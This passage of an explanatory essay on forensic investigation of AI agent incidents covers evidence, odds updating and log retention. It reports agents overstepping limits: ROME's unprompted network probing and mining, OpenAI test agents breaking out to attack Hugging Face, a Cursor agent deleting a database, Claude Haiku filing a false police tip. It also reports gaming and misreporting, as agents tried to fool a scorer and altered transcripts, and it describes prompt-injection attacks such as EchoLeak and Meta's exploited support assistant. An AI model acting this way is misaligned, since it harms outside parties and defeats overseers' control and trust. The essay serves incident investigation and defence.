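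| Tool permissions and credentials | Overreach, if the agent obtained access that nobody gave it | That form of overreach, if the company had issued the access |

Activity logs are the best evidence on compromise, misuse and overreach because they show the order of events. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each important action back to its origin and marking it as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. This requires care with labels because, when OpenClaw passes part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript records the task as a message from the "user". An investigator who read only that file could accuse an employee of giving an order that the main agent wrote. The full transcript may also include reasoning and tool calls that the employee never saw, because OpenClaw hides them from the user with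 some models.

Documentation matters most for separating designed permissiveness from misconfiguration. OpenClaw keeps earlier copies of its settings file with the date of the last change, so an investigator can work out roughly which settings applied on a given day. Few companies will have as good a record of why someone changed the settings. Even a complete change log may not reveal the cause. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote its explanation that each change had looked beneficial, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

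Tool information shows what the agent could reach and whose authority it used. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording, for every tool call, whether the agent acted with the user's permissions or its own. When an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, that entry would expose the confused deputy. They also list the tools an agent had, which help show how permissive the design was, separately from the tools it used, which help show what happened. Some facts will be in neither list. Ezell and colleagues note that if an agent works in a browser, its log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

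### How much a clue should move the odds

A clue is worth more the more often it appears under one explanation and the less often under the others. The figures below are assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real incidents. Suppose the investigator begins with odds of 1 to 4 that an outsider took control of the assistant, which is a probability of 20%. The rule for updating is:

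odds after = odds before × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the share of compromises in which the clue appears, and *p*₂ is the share of other cases in which it appears.

Suppose first that valid credentials appear in 90% of misuse cases and 70% of compromises, since an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal a password. If the 90% also holds for the remaining explanations, the likelihood ratio for compromise is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The odds of compromise fall from 1:4 to about 1:5, and the probability from 20% to 16%. A security team could therefore spend a week confirming that every login was genuine and learn almost nothing about which explanation is right.

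Now suppose the log shows that, just before sending the file, the assistant read an outsider's instruction to send it. If this happens in 80% of compromises and 4% of other cases, the ratio is 20. The odds of compromise become 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

That result depends mostly on the 4%. A mailbox that strangers write to every day may contain attempted injections that had no effect, and one could easily precede an unrelated mistake. If such an instruction appeared in 20% of other cases, the ratio would be only 4 and the odds would be even. The evidence is stronger if the email gives the exact address that received the file, because coincidence is then much less plausible.

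Not finding an instruction is also evidence, but it is weaker if the log is incomplete. With the original figures, finding no instruction in a complete log lowers the probability of compromise from 20% to about 5%. If the log had only a 50% chance of capturing the instruction, the probability would fall only to about 13%. The investigator therefore needs to know what the system recorded before drawing conclusions from a missing instruction.

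Clues that come from the same fact should not count twice. For example, an email and a line of reasoning text that quotes it are almost one clue. The 83% applies only to whether an outsider started the leak, not to whether permissive settings also contributed.

### What the public record left open about EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much analysts can establish without internal records. They didn't need to estimate the probability of a compromise, because the researchers who demonstrated the attack could say what they had done, but it was uncertain why the attack worked.

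Ezell and colleagues could name the contributing factors but could not fully explain any of them. The design of the software around Copilot's model was not public, so outsiders could not fully determine its limitations. Nobody had given a good description of which kinds of email would succeed, and the public record didn't show whether the model had recognised the hidden commands as malicious.

That last uncertainty affects the repair. Clearer marking of outside text might help if the model couldn't tell whose instructions it was reading, but it would probably do little if the model could tell and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, the model's reasoning text, and the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences and the later patch. With those, investigators could judge whether Microsoft's repair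 was adequate and how much risk remained.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigator's confidence should depend on what the investigator can access. In their invented example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, which holds the model and its training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has only its logs and documents, can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's search store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. This supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator that sees only outputs, from a model that has since changed, can report that the behaviour was harmful but not where it came from.

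The party harmed first often holds the evidence that disappears soonest, while the developer has the more lasting records. A company that bought its AI assistant should state in its findings which records it never saw.

### Records that expire or were never kept

AI providers may delete relevant records before an investigation begins. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. This is reasonable for privacy, but it skews the evidence because records of suspected misuse can be kept much longer than records of a permissive setting that nobody flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers *zero data retention*, under which they store nothing by default, so the customer's own logs may be the only record.

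A 30-day limit on log retention can easily be too short. On 18 July 2026, during a test on random websites, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account to the Philadelphia police about a real unsolved killing. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the submission, so logs kept for only 30 days would no longer have included it.

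The EU's AI Act sets a higher minimum, requiring companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note, however, that amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 or later. They add that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls or changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may be too short if an attacker plants false memories gradually. A full root-cause investigation of agent misbehaviour could also take weeks or months, according to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported by The Decoder.

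Keeping every log forever is risky because an assistant's log may contain the same salaries that the payroll leak exposed. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation opens, and storing logs for longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. Incident reports can then use redacted versions. Pustozerova and colleagues give another reason for companies to disclose less than they keep, which is that someone might attack a system purely to force its secrets into the resulting report. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim, which would give companies a financial reason to keep the evidence.

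A log that survives may still be wrong. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) finds that agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. Comparing independent records can expose such changes. With OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript suggests that the transcript was altered.

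*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that puts recording out of the agents' reach. Separate recorders sit at five points an agent must pass through to act: model calls, tool use, messages to other agents, memory writes and task delegation. They number their entries, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. Before the system goes into service, the deployer signs and publishes a statement of what the recorders will log. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has gone missing, which is much more suspicious. This works only for the channels that the recorders cover.

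### Reasoning text and confessions

Reasoning text is tempting evidence because it reads like a statement of motive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that, to be trusted, the text must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors combined to produce the decision. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with six kinds of hint, in which models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases.

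An outsider's email resembles a planted hint, since both are text in the input that changes the output. If models disclosed injections as rarely as they disclosed hints, their reasoning would not mention most successful injections. The rate may well not carry over, because test questions differ from office work. Still, the possibility is reason enough not to rule out compromise just because the reasoning never mentions the email.

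The problem also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a user who asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and its reasoning gave no sign that it would override the request. An investigator may not even have the original reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that for leading models such as Claude and Gemini, OpenClaw could store only the summaries the providers chose to release.

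Reasoning text is more useful when the agent openly states a plan before acting, because an investigator can check the plan against the actions that followed. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a strategy to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests.

Running the request again is a weak check because the agent may act differently each time. Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw identical requests under the same conditions and got different traces. Asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. If the payroll assistant reads the suspicious email again and does nothing, that single rerun doesn't rule out the email as the cause.

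An agent's explanation after the event deserves still less weight. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. When asked to explain, the agent produced what the founder, Jer Crane, called "a written confession". It listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had decided "on my own" to delete the data to fix a credential mismatch.

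The confession may be accurate, but a model asked to account for a deleted database might well apologize whether the deletion followed from its own bad plan, a vague order or an outsider's instruction. The ratio in the odds calculation is therefore probably close to 1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models acknowledge the influence of hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which is another reason for caution because a confession is a final answer. Sardianos and colleagues' design stores an agent's account of itself as something to be explained, never as a link in the chain of causes.

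The useful parts of the PocketOS confession are the claims an investigator can check. The agent said nobody had asked it to delete anything, which the user's prompts would confirm or refute. It mentioned a credential mismatch, which should have left an error in the tool logs. The investigator also needs the permission records to find out who gave the agent access that let it delete the database.

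## Testing whether an outsider took control

Once the records are safe, the investigator can test the rival explanations. It usually makes sense to start with compromise, because an intruder who still has access can do more damage and destroy evidence while others debate the settings.

The investigator looks for unexplained access, changed code or settings, instructions written by an outsider, and timing that links one of these to the harm. A clean result on any of these tests is weaker evidence against outside control than it seems.

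| Test | What a clean result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained access or credentials | Stolen passwords and rogue accounts, as far back as the logs go | Prompt injection, or an intruder using a valid key in an ordinary way |
| Changed code or settings | Tampering with the parts that somebody compared with a trusted copy | Tampering elsewhere, changes the intruder reversed, and attacks that need no change |
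| Instructions from an outsider | Prompt injection through the channels that the log covers | Text from unlogged channels, or text saved in the agent's memory weeks earlier |
| Timing | An immediate link between a particular clue and the harm | Delayed effects, such as a key stolen one week and used the next |

### What the tests can miss

To test for unexplained access, investigators look for the owner of every session, account and key in use around the time of the harm. Shared credentials make this much harder. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI says that many of its research jobs used the same credential for Artifactory, the internal service from which its agents installed software packages. A log that records only the credential can't show which agent used it.

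The test also gives false alarms. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an Artifactory account that nobody had authorised, along with new plugins and altered settings. The company's own agents were responsible, though the changes looked like the work of an intruder with administrator rights. An investigator who finds unexplained access still has to identify who or what got in.

To check for changed code, the investigator compares the running system with a trusted copy and then checks whether the altered part ever ran. OpenAI's agents also attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software before it reaches the people who run it. They got Artifactory to store their own version of a software package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any job had loaded the altered version, so the tampering can't explain any of the damage. If a job had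 run the package, this would have been one of the clearest kinds of compromise, because an investigator could have compared the two versions line by line.

Outside instructions are harder to assess because the investigator has to establish who wrote the text, that it asked for the harmful act, and that the model read it before acting. Investigators can easily forget to check who wrote it, but an alarming instruction in an agent's input may have come from a colleague, a test script or another agent.

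A delay between a break-in and the harm doesn't disprove a connection. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who looked only at that day's events would not have learned how the keys got there.

### Alerts on the ROME training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a language model built to work as an agent. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated it as an ordinary security incident and suspected either misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

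Both were sensible guesses, since intruders often use hijacked servers for mining. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when ROME was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions that led to the traffic. In one case it had opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address. The task prompts contained no request for mining or remote access.

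How much a coincidence like this proves depends on how often the agent was active anyway. If the agent runs code for a share *f* of the time, and *n* separate alerts have nothing to do with it, the chance that all of them happen to fall in its active periods is:

*f*ⁿ

Suppose the agent is active 30% of the time and there are six alerts. The chance that all six fall within its active periods by coincidence is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If the agent is active 90% of the time, the chance is about 53%, and the match is almost no evidence of a link. Activity on a busy training server may well be closer to 90%, so it matters that the ROME team matched the traffic to specific episodes and not just to the hours when training was under way. Alerts that arrive in one burst should count as one, because the formula assumes independent alerts.

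The timing and the logs together are convincing evidence that ROME's own actions produced the traffic, but weaker evidence of why it acted. The paper concludes that the behaviour emerged spontaneously from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. However, an agent reads more than its task prompt. The team built many of its training tasks from public code repositories and developer forums, and text from either could in principle contain a planted instruction. The paper's account of the alerts mentions no search for such an instruction and does not identify who controlled the outside address.

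Agent overreach still seems the more likely explanation, partly because the misbehaviour took such different forms. Searching the material ROME read in those episodes would have strengthened that conclusion.

### Who attacked Hugging Face

Identifying an agent as the source took longer when one company held the alerts and another held the agent's records. In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and said it didn't know which model was behind it. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Both suggestions implied that a hostile person had chosen the tool. The company also reported the intrusion to the police.

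The press took it the same way. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from hackers using AI to AI-led hacking operations, and Fortune (2026) mentioned it alongside an autonomous ransomware attack. The evidence at the time pointed to an intruder and a high degree of automation, but it didn't show that anyone had wanted Hugging Face attacked.

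OpenAI did not know it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on its research systems, but nobody linked this to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this a favourite detail of the affair.

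The matching credentials were suggestive, but several parties can hold the same leaked key. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which were stronger evidence of a match.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had been testing the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

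OpenAI also stated that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the activity on its own systems. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened, and that the two companies made the connection only by comparing what each had found.

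The details kept changing after that. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside server the agent used as a base and checked them against its own records.

That server ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, and early coverage suggested that the agent had got into Modal's systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, in fact, a Modal customer had left a service unsecured and nobody had broken into Modal itself. Applying the label to Modal's system instead of the customer's would have wrongly attributed the customer's security failure to Modal.

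Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists further corrections. On 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test. It also withdrew its stronger wording about answer keys and described only an apparent connection between the test and the datasets the agents had opened. The reported length of the campaign also needed correcting. The agents had been active for about four and a half days but inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half. Dubach argues that dated corrections like these are a sign of healthy reporting and that changing the claims silently would be the real failure.

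### Why the agents did it

The motive remained unclear until 26 August, when OpenAI and a team working with METR published separate reports. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as cheating "by finding the solutions online". According to the report, they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to ExploitGym.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion for METR. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a *flag*, a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up an unauthorised message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

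The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed. In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI largely agrees with this account and acknowledges that in many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag.

METR's explanation seems better. It relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading, but their actions also support it, since an agent that can generate an answer has little reason to steal it. The transcripts also undermine an earlier impression that the agents hadn't realised they were hacking. OpenAI quotes one agent that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while discussing the attack.

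The finding is not settled, partly because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. They could not question the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The broad order of events is therefore more reliable than the order within a busy hour.

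### Compromise at Hugging Face, overreach at OpenAI

"Compromise" was from the first day the correct term for what happened to Hugging Face, because an unauthorised party had run code on its servers, taken its credentials and read private data. The term remained correct after the attacker turned out to be agents that had escaped from a test, because it does not depend on the agents' motive.

OpenAI's systems also failed the tests for unexplained access and changed settings, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had "compromised" Artifactory. That word fairly describes what happened to Artifactory. Using it to explain the agents' behaviour, however, would imply that somebody had taken control of them, and there is no sign that anyone did.

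The message board offers the best check for outside control, because an outsider who wanted to steer the agents could have posted there. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

This makes it very unlikely that outsiders ran the board, but a few hostile messages could still have gone undetected. If an outsider had posted 10 of the roughly 63,000 messages, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 1.6% chance of including any of them. The stronger evidence is that the investigators could follow the attack from one agent's discovery to the next without needing an outsider to explain it.

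For OpenAI's models, agent overreach is the better label. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were instructed to use one specific weakness in each target and warned that other approaches would fail. Nobody had asked them to attack another company. But OpenAI's deliberate choices contributed. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most the models could do. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get.

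Some evidence suggests that these choices mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding agent. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and knew what to look for, so the real effect may well be smaller, but even a much smaller effect would mean that the missing safeguards mattered.

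The label also affected what people noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. When other responders found the unauthorised administrator account on 5 July, they treated it as a break-in. They closed the hole, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had found another way onto the internet.

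OpenAI's staff had correctly described the activity once as a test and once as a break-in, but neither description led them to ask why the agents kept doing it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or its significance. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the result of models resorting to bad strategies on hard tasks.

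### Whether prompt injection counts as compromise

In the cases so far, somebody or something entered an account or server without permission. Prompt injection may not involve any such entry. In the payroll story, the outsider only sent an email, and the assistant did the rest with its own valid login.

The case for calling this compromise is that the outsider ends up in control. The assistant uses its access for a stranger's purposes, against the wishes of the people it works for, and they are just as badly off whether the stranger used a sentence or a stolen password. The label also prompts the right response. A company that thinks it has been attacked will keep the email, look for others like it and warn other companies that use the same assistant. It may do none of this if it thinks the leak is a quirk of the software.

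On the other hand, nothing was broken into, and the assistant did the job the company had installed it to do. An investigator could point to the altered version of the software package swapped at OpenAI, but a prompt injection may leave the model, the code and the settings unchanged. *Let It Flow* lists resistance to prompt injection among the properties a safe agent should have, which suggests that a successful injection is at least partly a defect in the agent. Calling it compromise could let the company that built or installed the agent present itself purely as a victim.

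Deciding which outside influences count as attacks is also difficult. A shopping agent, for example, reads product pages that sellers wrote to influence buyers. If every outside text that changes what an agent does counts as an attack, almost every agent that browses the web is compromised many times a day, which makes the term "compromised" too broad to be useful.

The test that separated the outsider from the former contractor seems best here: whether the company had delegated such decisions to the assistant. If the company had kept them for its staff, an outsider whose text gets the assistant to decide anyway has taken control of the decision. EchoLeak was clearly a compromise, because nobody had given outsiders a say in whether Copilot released confidential data. The report can then describe the payroll leak as "compromise of the assistant's instructions, with no account or server entered",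 and record separately what the assistant had permission to send.

This approach depends on evidence of what the company had delegated, and that evidence is often poor. It also works rather badly for agents that instruct each other. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to give that order, so the message worked somewhat like an injection. But it came from within the same company's test, and no outsider gained anything by it. Agent overreach is the more informative label, with a note that another agent applied the pressure.

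### Binance's attackers and Binance's own tool

Outsiders were undoubtedly involved in the Binance theft. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that they stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange on 29 October 2026, after months of infiltration. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Binance, they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own internal AI tools.

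The test for changed code can find evidence like the tampered developer tool, which makes compromise the right label for the theft as a whole. The role of the AI tools is less clear. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. The attackers may have used a stolen account to give a tool orders, or planted text for it to read, or the tool may already have given ordinary staff more access than they needed. The attackers are to blame in each case, but Binance's choices matter much more in the last.

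Landymore's (2026) headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to employees who were writing software by telling an AI model what they wanted. This may have given the attackers an opening, but the headline leaves out the fake interview and the months of preparation. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a security expert's broader view that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, and that the hack exposed risks from both fake interviews and poorly secured AI at work.

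Binance first responded to the incident as a break-in, rebuilding systems and withdrawing credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). Those steps should shut out the people who got in. Whether another intruder could use the AI tool in the same way depends on what the tool was allowed to access before the attack, and on who had decided that.

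## Establishing what the system was designed to allow

A permission baseline for Binance's AI tool would record what the tool could reach before the theft and who had decided that. A company may not have such a record ready when something goes wrong, so the investigator has to reconstruct one for the time of the harm. Current settings are a poor substitute because somebody has probably tightened them since.

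### Rebuilding the baseline

The investigator first picks a time, and every entry in the baseline should describe the system as it was then. For the payroll leak, that time is 14:12 on 3 April, when the assistant sent the file.

Access rights are the natural place to start. An account often inherits rights from a group or role, and a settings page may list only those assigned directly, so the investigator needs the full list, including inherited rights. If nobody exported the settings in time, the investigator may be able to reconstruct them by taking the current settings and undoing every change made after 14:12. The investigator can then test those settings on a copy of the system with a dummy payroll file. The test should call the send command directly rather than go through the assistant, because the assistant might refuse today what it did in April, and the test is meant to show what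 the software would have allowed regardless of what the model chose.

Investigators need to check default settings against the version that was running on the day of the incident. A fresh installation of that version is better evidence than the vendor's current manual, because the vendor may have changed the defaults since then, possibly in response to the incident.

Written policy is easier to find, but its date and scope both matter. A handbook that forbids staff to send payroll data outside the company may not cover what the assistant is allowed to send on its own.

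Product documentation shows what the developer told people to expect. Companies edit their web pages, so archived copies are more reliable evidence of what they said at the time. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) dates from 4 December 2025, but it now opens with an announcement from 19 March 2026, which Meta amended a day later. In December, Meta was testing its AI support assistant on Facebook and only "exploring" other apps. A reader who mistook the March announcement for the original text would think Meta had promised far more in December than it had.

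Approvals are the best evidence of intent, provided the investigator reads what the approver read. A manager who signed off on "assistant may answer document requests" probably did not mean to allow the release of everyone's salary. If the approval request listed the folders, including payroll, the signature is much stronger evidence that the manager meant to allow it.

The change history puts all this in chronological order. It should cover neighbouring systems as well as the assistant. Suppose the personnel department moved its files into a shared folder that the assistant could already read. From that day the assistant could read the payroll, even though its rights had not changed and its own change log was empty.

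For the open-settings version of the payroll story, the finished baseline might look like this:

| Part of the baseline | Entry for 14:12 on 3 April | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the system could do | Send any file in the shared folders to any address | Exported settings, and a test on a copy |
| What the rules allowed | Staff could not send payroll data outside; no rule covered the assistant | Staff handbook, January edition |
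| What people had been told | The assistant "answers requests for documents" | Launch email to staff |

The investigator should then compare the baseline with the activity log. If the log contains an action that the baseline lists as impossible, either the baseline is wrong or somebody bypassed a control. Long-standing practice can matter too. If the assistant had been sending personnel files to an outside accountant every month and managers knew, the company had accepted this use in practice, whatever its handbook said.

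### Four findings that look alike

The baseline shows that the assistant could send the payroll file to a stranger, but not yet why. Someone may have decided to allow it, or the setting may be a default that nobody reconsidered. The company may have meant to set narrower permissions, or the developer may have intended a check that the software never ran. The assistant has the same power in all four cases, and a good investigation needs to tell them apart.

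| Finding | Document that supports it | Test that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate permission | An approval, dated before the harm, by someone who could see what it allowed | Every control runs as specified and the action still succeeds |
| Default nobody reconsidered | A change history with no edit to the setting, and no record of a review | A fresh installation of the same version has the same setting |
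| Misconfiguration | A design or approval that is narrower than the live setting | The action fails once the intended setting is in place |
| Missing check | A requirement or test plan that calls for the check | The same request fails by another route where the check does run |

A deliberate permission and a default that nobody reconsidered are both designed permissiveness, but different people made the decision. In the payroll case, the company's manager may have opened the folders, or the developer may have left them open by default and the company never checked. Comparing the settings with a fresh installation can mislead, because a manager who reviewed the default and chose to keep it would leave no edit in the change history. The investigator should therefore also look for minutes or a security review.

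Misconfiguration and a missing check both depart from what somebody intended. To tell them apart, an analyst can ask whether an administrator could have stopped the action by changing an available setting. If so, the fault is in the settings. Otherwise, somebody has to write or repair code.

Documents used to establish what a company intended should predate the harm. After a leak, the company has a strong incentive to remember that it meant the settings to be tighter, because a mistake is usually less embarrassing to admit than a deliberate choice. That memory may be accurate, but if no older document supports it, the report should leave undetermined whether the settings were an intended default or a misconfiguration.

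Any of the four can also coexist with an attack. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes a 2025 incident in which someone planted a malicious prompt in an extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Amazon's cloud division traced the intrusion to a wrongly scoped access token, which gave more access than it should have, so a misconfiguration made the compromise possible.

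It also helps to make a separate finding for each control, because a single label for the whole system, such as "misconfigured", may describe none of them correctly. In the payroll case, the company might have opened the folders deliberately, never thought about the list of permitted addresses, and ordered an approval step that the developer failed to connect.

### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, people used Meta's AI support assistant to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. How to classify the incident depends largely on whether the system was meant to include a check.

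Meta (2026) had announced the assistant in March as a way to resolve account problems "from start to finish". It could take actions such as resetting passwords on Facebook, with Instagram to follow "in the future". Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, in "select cases" in the United States and Canada. So users could have learned from the announcement that an AI system might help someone back into an Instagram account, but the announcement didn't explain how the system would check who owned the account.

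404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story, describing a video in which a hacker asks the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant then sends a code to the new address, and the hacker reads it back. The check worked, but it showed only that the hacker could open their own mailbox, not that they owned the account.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the Meta breach. Meta's filing there dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The only entry in the form's field for describing the breach is "Other".

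*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which hackers breached 20,000. The hackers may have reset the passwords of the remaining accounts but failed to get in, though neither source explains the difference. Meta's count for one state is an upper bound, because some of the people who logged in after a reset may have been the rightful owners.

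### A hack, or only a request

Many reports treated this as hacking. Krebs on Security (2026) described instructions for tricking the assistant and quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared it to social engineering, in which a caller talks a support worker into giving access to an account. The headline in this week in security was *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. On this view, the attackers were hacking, even if their requests were polite, because they lied about who they were and got into accounts they had no right to enter.

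Others thought the word gave Meta too much credit. 404 Media wrote in its headline that the hackers "simply" asked. Stahie (2026) went further with the title *Hackers didn't hack Instagram; they just asked Meta AI*, although the article still describes attackers persuading a chatbot and a vulnerability that Meta patched. Willison (2026) thought the case barely qualified as prompt injection and faulted Meta for connecting a support bot to the entire account recovery process.

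The two camps are mostly labelling different systems. For the owner of an Instagram account, the incident was a compromise. It is harder to say whether the assistant was compromised, because the hacker was its user, typing in the box meant for users, and it treated the request much as it would have treated a genuine one. The hacker therefore resembles the former contractor who asked for the payroll file more than the outsider who planted instructions in an email.

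The comparison isn't perfect, because the contractor asked openly and the hackers pretended to be someone else. But a false identity only works where nothing checks identity effectively, so whether Meta's system failed or was simply permissive depends on what checks Meta had meant it to make.

### Meta's explanation

In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that "a bug in a separate code path" meant the system didn't properly compare the email address a person supplied with the one on the account. The system therefore sent a password reset link to the unfamiliar address when it should have rejected the request. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone likewise told Isaac and Tan that internal back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

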